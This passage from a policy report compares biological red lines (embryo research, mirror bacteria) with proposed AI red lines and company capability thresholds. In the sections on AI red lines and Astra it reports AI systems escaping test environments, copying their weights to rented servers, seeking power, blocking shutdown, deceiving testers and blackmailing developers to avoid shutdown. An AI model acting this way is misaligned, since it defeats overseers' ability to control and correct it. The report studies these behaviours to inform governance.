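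Calls to revise the 14-day limit appeared at once. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues argued in Nature that it had always been a policy compromise to make room for research, not the point at which an embryo acquires moral status. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, still prohibited growing embryos past 14 days that year. In 2021 it removed the prohibition without setting a new limit. It asked for public discussion in each country and, where the public and the law supported such research, specialist review of individual projects.

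This changed nothing for British laboratories, which remained bound by the 1990 Act. It mattered more in the United States, where no federal statute sets a limit and privately funded scientists had relied on such guidelines.

The HFEA has since proposed 28 days. Between the second and fourth weeks the embryo forms its basic body plan, and mistakes at this stage cause miscarriages and birth defects. Scientists have very little tissue from this period, whereas later tissue is easier to obtain from terminated pregnancies. Supporters add that a four-week embryo has no nervous system able to feel pain.

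The limit is in the statute, so the authority cannot change it. Parliament would have to amend the Act before any British laboratory could lawfully grow an embryo to day 15. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* records that the Lords were still debating in June 2026 whether British fertility law was adequate. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, undertook a review of the limit. Its *Public dialogue* describes interactive exhibits in which members of the public weighed different ways of governing embryo research.

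### Embryo models have no day one

Scientists can now also get stem cells to form structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. These stem-cell-based embryo models have no moment of fertilisation, so the 14-day limit has no obvious starting point.

A 14-day limit counted from the day a scientist combines the cells would come too late for some embryo models. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days. The limit would have let the team grow them for six more days, well past the stage the Warnock Committee wanted to protect. The primitive streak is a better trigger, but it can also fail, because some models resemble later stages without ever forming a normal streak.

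Australia's law defines an embryo partly by whether it could develop as far as the primitive streak. In 2021 the country's regulator decided that embryo models made from reprogrammed skin cells at Monash University met this definition, so scientists needed a licence to make them. In Britain, the Lords' ruling in the cloning case extended the 1990 Act to embryos made without fertilisation, but it did not settle how complete a model must be to count as an embryo. Since 2024, British researchers have relied on a voluntary code that requires an oversight committee to review projects but sets no single limit on how many days a model may be grown.

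Other approaches are still under discussion. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) reports that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for research on the models. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) examines the prospect that France could address such models when it next updates its bioethics law.

### Learning or erosion

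The NIH's director could change the recombinant DNA rules on the advice of a committee that met in public. The evidence concerned the risk the rules were meant to address, that an engineered microbe would escape and cause disease. It could also have led to stricter rules, since the Asilomar statement described its risk classes as interim, to be revised upward or downward, and an outbreak among laboratory workers would presumably have raised them. The NIH was therefore learning when it relaxed the rules, even if it acted slightly ahead of its own experiments.

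The 14-day limit is harder to judge. Parliament has a better claim to change it than a committee of scientists would, and researchers can explain much of what they would gain from two more weeks. But no experiment can establish when an embryo begins to deserve protection, and no one has refuted the committee's reason for stopping at the primitive streak. Opponents of 28 days can fairly say that the limit held as long as it didn't prevent any research, and that scientists will ask for a later one when they can keep embryos alive for longer.

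Supporters answer that the limit was a bargain between people who disagreed, and that the same Parliament can openly make a new one. This is a good defence of the procedure, but it also implies that 14 days was never a red line in the strict sense, since a red line is supposed to hold even when crossing it becomes more useful.

People who draft AI limits could copy the NIH's later procedure, with published proposals, open debate and committee members from outside the field. They should also state in advance what kind of evidence would justify changing a limit. A company that wants a looser limit would then have to show that the danger is smaller than the drafters believed, not just that its next model would be more valuable than they expected.

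## Mirror bacteria: a restriction proposed before the capability exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed that nobody create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years before anyone could. The biologists who met at Asilomar, by contrast, were dealing with experiments that their colleagues had already begun.

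### What a mirror organism would be

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. These molecules work by fitting together, and one of the wrong hand usually doesn't fit. The synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala put it this way in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*: "My left glove won't fit my right hand." In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so such a bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

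*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) gave the warning in Science and summarised a 299-page technical report. Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut. The immune system normally kills them, but it has to recognise them first, which depends on molecules fitting together. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system and do not reliably provoke antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.

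Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have fewer nutrients to live on, but Adamala and colleagues think it could find enough. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Releasing mirror viruses might reduce the bacteria's numbers, but according to the technical report, quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, this has "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

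### How sure the scientists are

Nobody has tested any of this on a living mirror cell, because none exists. The experiments on single proteins are evidence, but the conclusions about whole bacteria and ecosystems are extrapolations. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that he and his colleagues lacked the information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be".

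The timing is also uncertain. The paper put the capability "at least a decade away", and two of its authors, writing for Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that more capable AI could shorten the wait considerably, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a National University of Singapore commentary in The Straits Times.

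The proposed exception for compelling evidence would be hard to use. Scientists could study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest, and a strong response would weaken the case for a ban. But the NIH was able to test recombinant DNA with live engineered bacteria, whereas the equivalent experiment here would require creating the organism the ban forbids. The ban might therefore last indefinitely even if the fears behind it were wrong.

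The authors could find only two possible uses for mirror bacteria, manufacturing mirror molecules and serving as living medicines inside patients, and there are other ways to do both. The objection is therefore not a serious one. Because so little would be lost, it seems reasonable to make anyone who wants to create the organism prove that it is safe.

The authors also rejected weakened microbes, the compromise that had worked for recombinant DNA. An accident or a mutation might defeat the safeguard. Even if the safeguard held, others could use the published methods to make mirror bacteria without it.

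### Scientists who gave up their own goal

Some of the authors had wanted to build mirror organisms. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped once she understood the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Most of the group were at first sceptical about the danger. They included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology.

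Mirror life is in one respect a better precedent for AI than human cloning. Some of the scientists best placed to create mirror bacteria had intended to do so until the evidence changed their minds, whereas the scientists with the skills to clone a human had never wanted to make a child. However, the mirror-life researchers gave up a goal that was at least ten years away, which is easier than giving up a working product.

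### Where to stop

A ban on living mirror cells alone would have no safety margin. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and they expect few reliable early warning signs. The trigger therefore has to be an earlier step, and scientists disagree about which one.

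Adamala and colleagues propose a ban on producing a complete mirror genome, a full set of mirror proteins, or an equivalent of either, so that anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. In 2018, China's limit on gene editing left no such steps between permitted and prohibited work.

Other scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ribosomes build a cell's proteins.

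| Stopping point | Where it appears | Likely cost to useful research |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror organism | American funding policy of July 2026 | Almost none |
| A complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Small, since medicines need only particular molecules |
| A mirror ribosome | Some scientists, according to WHO | Possibly large, since it might make mirror proteins for drugs |
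| Purchases of mirror DNA and RNA components (monitored, not banned) | Adamala and colleagues, as an idea to consider | Paperwork and delay |

The case against an early limit is medical. The body breaks mirror molecules down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them, so drugs made from them could last longer. The Straits Times commentary cites etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on a January 2025 expert meeting, therefore separates mirror components from anything that can replicate itself, so that regulators can control self-replicating systems without stifling work on components.

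These medicines show that mirror molecules are useful, but drug companies developed them without a mirror ribosome. Stopping short of a mirror ribosome would mainly affect future drugs, perhaps large mirror proteins that are expensive to make by chemistry alone. That could still be a real loss. But no medicine requires a complete mirror genome, so banning one would do patients very little harm.

Even that limit is imprecise. Under the proposal, an incomplete set of mirror proteins would count if it were "sufficient to enable the construction of a mirror cell". Nobody knows how many proteins that is, because nobody has built such a cell. A regulator would have to set the threshold well below the best estimate and add up work done across several laboratories.

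The margin could also shrink without anyone making a forbidden part. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported assembling a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals. The cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues want most research on synthetic cells to continue because of its value to basic science. But a reliable way to build ordinary cells from scratch would remove one of the main obstacles to building mirror cells, so they ask for regular reviews of the limits as science advances.

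The Singapore commentary suggests increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. This resembles the containment scale from Asilomar, and it would suit the ribosome, where the benefits and the danger are both plausible. It works less well as a replacement for a fixed limit later in the research, because if each stage is only slightly riskier than the last, reviewers may never find a good point to say no.

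### What has been agreed since

The authors planned conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. A separate American workshop drew more than 125 people, and *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) discussed how to develop governance alongside the science. By July 2026 almost all researchers agreed that nobody should make mirror life, but they still found it hard to decide where to draw the line, according to BBC Science Focus.

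Official bodies have mostly issued advice. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reviews the first year's response, which included guidance from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, and an appeal from a 2025 meeting held in the spirit of Asilomar. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but it only advises UNESCO and cannot bind member states. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. It proposed a global forum to define red lines, which the board had not yet done itself.

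The most forceful rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote extends the term to creating mirror organisms. Scientists whose work may have become such research must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of applicants' declarations that their work is not of this kind. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

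The prohibition covers research that "seeks" a forbidden outcome, so even a failed attempt to create a mirror organism would break it. But the policy does not mention mirror genomes, proteins or ribosomes. A project with another stated aim would go to independent review only if it had the potential to produce the forbidden outcome, and the definition of potential excludes outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Work on precursors will therefore probably fall outside the rule while a mirror organism remains ten years away. Review would begin only when the danger was much closer, which Adamala and colleagues hoped to avoid.

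The policy also exempts purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries or institutions on an American list of concern. Universities that receive federal money must report relevant private projects each year, but private laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping everyone would require a new statute.

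The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Much of the criticism concerns its effect on ordinary infectious-disease research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The same article reports that no government has passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage. In early October 2026 there was still no globally binding prohibition.

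### The comparison with AI

People who want to prohibit superintelligence before anyone can build it face the same problem of evidence as those who want to restrict mirror bacteria. They have to argue from partial results about something that does not yet exist, and fully testing their fears might cause the disaster they want to prevent. In both fields, the precursors are useful. Copying is also a danger in both, because the first team to build a mirror bacterium would show others how to do it, and a stolen AI model can be copied and stripped of its safeguards.

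AI researchers can experiment on weaker models, an advantage biologists lack because they have no weaker living mirror bacterium to study. If today's systems resist correction in tests, that is some evidence that stronger ones may too, although good behaviour in a weak model is less reassuring. On the other hand, a mirror cell either replicates or it doesn't, whereas AI capabilities improve gradually, so developers can always argue that the dangerous level is still some way off.

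Mirror life differs from frontier AI most in commercial demand. James Smith, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate that making mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. An investor who paid that would own an organism with hardly any use. AI companies can sell each more capable model and spend the revenue on the next. A rule that only withholds public money may therefore hold back mirror life for some time, because few private funders have a reason to pay for it. The same rule would barely slow frontier AI, because private companies mostly fund it.

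Mirror life could still attract people who do not expect a profit. The RAND researchers describe scientists who reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk, and governments that might want a weapon. RAND's strategy is therefore to work openly with rival scientific powers, especially China, because a ban limited to allies might start the competition it was meant to prevent.

Drug companies could also come to rely on mirror ribosomes. They would then have a financial reason to oppose restrictions on them, and would have funded part of the work towards a mirror cell. Restricting the ribosomes would be easiest before any company depends on them, but their medical value is also hardest to judge at that stage.

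## The red lines named in international AI statements

Campaigners for AI red lines have drawn up lists of things that AI systems should not do, or that people should not do with them. They made lists because, unlike the biologists who warned against making mirror bacteria, they have no single object to forbid. Most items on these lists are easy to agree with but hard to test.

### The lists of 2024 and 2025

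In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences on catastrophic risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines:

- Replication: a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power-seeking: it must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
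- Weapons: it must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- Cyberattacks: it must not be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- Deception: it must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the other red lines, because a system that can fool its testers can pass the test for any other red line. A system breaks the line on replication if it is able to copy itself, even if it has never done so, whereas the line on power-seeking covers only what a system does.

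The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. The market condition would put pressure on companies whose own governments were lax, and none of the cloning texts had a similar consequence.

Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", as Raman and colleagues record. The word "unless" makes the limit conditional. The companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, provided that outsiders or staff could tell when a model had breached one. At the same summit, 27 governments and the European Union said they would also define thresholds by the next summit,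 in Paris in February 2025. That summit produced none, which left the companies to set their own.

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse particular lines, but its examples of forbidden uses include killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, passing an AI system off as a human, producing child sexual abuse material, and manipulating whole populations with better-than-expert persuasion. Its examples of forbidden behaviours are self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of cyber-attack agents, and being impossible to shut down at once if people lose control of the system. Power-seeking and deception are not among the examples.

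The organisers then held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas came up independently each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is only mild evidence of agreement, because the same campaign convened all the workshops. The agreement also covers only broad areas, which may not be enough to produce a text. Nearly every government at the UN opposed cloning babies, but they still could not agree on one.

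### Four lines put to the test

For each of four proposed red lines, the table gives one illustrative example that clearly crosses the line and one that clearly does not. This follows the method in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's site.

| Proposed line | Clearly acceptable | Clearly unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication without authorisation | An engineer starts ten more copies to serve customers | An agent copies its weights to a rented server and starts them unasked |
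| Help with weapons of mass destruction | A model explains how vaccines work | A model guides a novice through making and spreading a pathogen |
| Uncontrolled cyber-attack agents | A bank hires a firm to attack a sealed copy of its network with an agent | Anyone can download an agent that shuts down power grids by itself |
| Power-seeking | An agent uses the computing time its user gave it | An agent grants itself administrator rights and blocks a shutdown |

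**Self-replication.** A tester would put the system in a sealed network, with access to its own weights and a spare machine, and check whether it makes a second working copy. This is about as clear as AI tests get. The harder cases mostly concern authorisation. If a user tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens, and the agent copies itself to a backup server, it is unclear whether the user approved the copy. An agent may also start helpers by calling the same model on its developer's servers, which creates more running instances without moving any weights.

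Drafters could close most of this gap by defining copying as any transfer of a model's weights outside a listed set of machines, and approval as a named person's agreement to that transfer beforehand. An inspector would then compare the log of copies with the log of approvals. The Beijing text is harder to narrow because it also covers building new systems "of similar or greater abilities", and AI companies increasingly use their models to help build such systems.

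A red line triggered only by a finished copy would also take effect late. Raman and colleagues want the threshold set several levels short of self-replication. Testers could test for each earlier step separately, such as obtaining the weights, paying for a server, and staying online after someone tries to remove the program.

**Weapons of mass destruction.** The usual test is an uplift study. Researchers give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet and the model, set both groups tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon, and have experts grade the results. The study measures the difference in scores, but someone still has to decide how big a difference is "substantial". Raman and colleagues define it only as more than detectable, and suggest that a 10% gain on a single measure such as accuracy might be detectable without being significant.

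The rule for interpreting a result can matter as much as the limit itself. Suppose the limit is a gain of 20 points, and a small study finds a gain of 12, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22. The model passes if the rule requires only the average to be below the limit, but fails if the whole interval must be below it. Raman and colleagues would treat an interval that crosses the limit as a reason to run a larger study, while a developer in a hurry would prefer to use the average.

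Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. If testers compare each model with last year's models, every release can add a small, permitted amount of help, and the total has no limit. Testers could instead compare it with people working without AI, but such people will eventually be hard to find.

A rule written only for general-purpose chatbots would not cover specialised tools. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model, which then generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were new, and the model predicted that these would be more toxic than known chemical weapons, but nobody made any of the molecules. Drafters would need to settle whether a list of predicted poisons counts as help to "design" a weapon.

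**Cyber-attack agents.** Testers can build a simulated company network with defences and count how many stages of an attack an agent completes without help, which gives a fairly objective result. But a security team hired to find weaknesses needs the same skills as an attacker, and an agent's actions may look identical in both cases, differing only in whether the network's owner agreed to them.

The Global Call deals with this by forbidding "uncontrolled release", so whether a release is allowed depends on who can get the agent. It is unclear whether the ban covers a release to 10,000 customers who have each shown a business licence. Another of the campaign's criteria is whether AI systems find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders fix them. A regulator could measure this, but the result would change whenever the defenders got quicker.

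Two versions of a red line can apply very differently to the same event. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Under the Beijing text, the question would be whether the attack showed an ability to cause serious loss. The Global Call's wording might not apply at all, since OpenAI had not released the agent to anyone.

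**Power-seeking.** Testers could give an agent an ordinary office task, leave spare passwords, money and computing power within its reach, and record what it takes beyond what the task needs. It is harder to decide when an agent has gained power "unduly". The OECD site's essay proposes a definition based on whether an action leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This seems far too broad, because it would cover an agent that installs a useful program or makes money for its owner's shop.

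The essay's other suggestion, a list of special cases, works better because a tester can see whether a system takes permissions nobody granted, keeps access after a task ends, switches off monitoring or resists shutdown. But the list leaves out a slower route to power that many researchers fear, in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that are legal, helpful and good at their jobs, and no single step looks undue. Power-seeking would therefore make a poor treaty clause, and is probably best treated as a reason for several narrower red lines.

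For all four, a good test result does not prove that a system will comply. The essay calls for developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will stay within the lines, but says that for current language models "probably they cannot". Taken literally, such a rule would stop frontier development until somebody invented a different kind of system, so a government could agree to a few modest-sounding prohibitions without realizing that they amounted to a moratorium. The essay accepts that development would stop, and points out that regulators require nuclear operators to prove that a plant is safe whether or not the operators yet know how to build a safe one.

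### What would justify a line

A red line is meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it, so it needs a stronger justification than an ordinary safety rule. That justification usually rests on how severe the harm would be, whether it could be undone, and how likely it is.

Weapons of mass destruction qualify mainly because of the severity of the harm. Self-replication qualifies mainly because it may be irreversible. A single stray copy might do nothing, but nobody could be sure of finding and deleting them all. Penalties after the event would also fail in such cases, because nobody could fine the company that built a system if people had permanently lost control of it. By the same standard, a chatbot that poses as a human looks like a matter for ordinary consumer law, since courts can stop the deception and compensate the victims, even when it is cruel.

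AI differs most from other dangerous industries in probability. The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for at most one accident that damages a reactor's core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, or about one a century across the country's roughly 95 reactors.

Nobody established these rates by waiting for accidents. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that something fails less than once in N tries, a tester needs about 3N tries without a failure:

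(1 − 1/N)³ᴺ ≈ 5%

For the aviation limit, that would mean three billion hours of flawless flying. Engineers instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. A 1975 study by American regulators applied this reasoning to whole nuclear plants, breaking a reactor accident down into component failures and human errors and giving each a probability.

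Jackson and colleagues explain why this does not carry over to AI. An engineer can list most of the ways a pump fails, but a general-purpose model might fail in settings its developer never imagined, and nobody can list those failures. Existing risk models mostly assume their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Checking would be laborious, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related. Past incidents are a poor guide because public databases of software flaws do not usually record whether an AI system helped in an attack.

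Deliberate misuse is a further problem because, unlike metal fatigue, it involves people searching for a weakness, in this case a prompt that makes the model misbehave. A failure rate of one in a million random prompts would mean little if an attacker could find the bad one in an afternoon and post it online.

Raman and colleagues respond by setting low limits on capability. They would treat a model as intolerable once it is "substantially more useful than baseline sources", such as the scientific literature, for the malicious use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They accept that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials, but they don't make this an exception because nobody can estimate that chance reliably.

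Limits set this low will sometimes stop harmless models. Raman and colleagues partly address this by saying that crossing some of their thresholds should lead to stronger precautions rather than a halt. That makes the thresholds easier to accept, but it also means that developers may sometimes continue to take an "intolerable" risk if they take more care.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The organisers of the Global Call had outlined steps towards an agreement. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines were clear and verifiable, and governments would discuss them in Geneva in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

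The panel published a preliminary report in July. According to The Next Web, its main finding was that AI capability is outpacing the understanding needed to govern it. This supports the case for limits but does not help negotiators decide where to set them.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or supply it to agree on international red lines, with independent verification. He also offered a rough threshold, telling the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". A regulator could use this threshold because it refers to observable events. The Hugging Face incident had already met it two months earlier. However, the Council cannot bind states, and Türk did not say what should happen to a system that crosses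 the threshold.

Two weeks later the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a joint statement with 20 other leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

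The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement (Hindustan Times, 2026). Nearly all frontier AI companies are based in the first two. The statement does not specify the thresholds or prohibit anything, so crossing one would lead only to a meeting. A meeting could still be useful if it happened within days and the governments attending had already agreed what they might do. The proposal is modest enough that the four countries could join later without giving anything up.

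At a summit in Washington in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping instead agreed to a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump ruled out a slowdown at once, telling reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

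The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. In 2024 the two countries had agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is vaguer, because each side can decide what counts as major and how much a person has to do to be involved. It appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

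In the same week, diplomats in Geneva were trying to turn a similar idea into law in talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the accord need not be binding.

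Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately stalling, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. The American delegation would not accept a treaty either. It sought a consensus statement and cited the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding outcome, while China was among the states open to a new protocol. Germany's chancellor and Turkey's foreign minister had both signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement two months earlier. Endorsing human control of AI in general evidently commits a government to very little on its own weapons.

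The line is also harder to draw than it was when governments began discussing it more than a decade ago. Many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war steer themselves for the last 500 metres to the target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). There is some human control because a person has chosen the target, but the operator may be unable to change the drone's course if a civilian walks into view. Armies now rely on such weapons, so a ban would require them to give up weapons that work.

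Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as governments did to write the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the largest military powers. The Global Call cites that treaty as a model. That approach made sense for landmines because each country that joined stopped laying its own mines and most of the harm was local. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would mostly bind countries that have no frontier model. It could still restrict what those countries buy, which is roughly the market pressure the Beijing scientists had in mind, but members would have to be willing to go without the best systems.

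By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement on AI red lines that the Global Call wanted by the end of the year, and they were not negotiating a treaty on them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was then asking countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

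## Company capability thresholds and what happened when models reached them

No treaty restricts how capable an AI model may become, so the limits that models reached in 2026 were ones companies had set for themselves. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, but each company chooses its own. OpenAI had promised to halt development if a model reached the highest level in its policy. On 7 August 2026 it announced that a model named Astra might have reached that level, and 27 days later it began releasing Astra to customers.

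### How a company framework works

A company's framework names a dangerous capability, the tests for it, and the safeguards that must be in place before the company goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

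OpenAI sets two levels for each capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, before the software's makers know about them, and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

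OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they treat its score as a minimum estimate of its capability. If the result is unclear, the company can call in experts or outside evaluators. The final determination reflects "holistic judgment" rather than the score alone, so whether a model has reached a level can still be disputed after testing.

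The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Before general release of such a model, the company must write a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company responds with safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It first applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of that threshold.

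All three companies judge for themselves what counts as "many", "severe" or "significant". OpenAI's promise to halt looks stricter than the other two, but outside readers disagreed about how much it meant. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, took Critical to mean that OpenAI should stop training the model and ideally return to an earlier version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document rarely specified how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

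### Which rules applied to Astra

When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for complying with new laws and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it still used the 2025 definition.

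The framework's old text was apparently still in force. It gives several pages of sample safeguards for High models but never describes what would meet a Critical standard, which is the one Astra needed. OpenAI had released its first High cyber model in February 2026, which gave it about six months' warning, but it still had not published a Critical standard by the time it needed one.

### What "halt" meant

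OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August. The next day, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said these would wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

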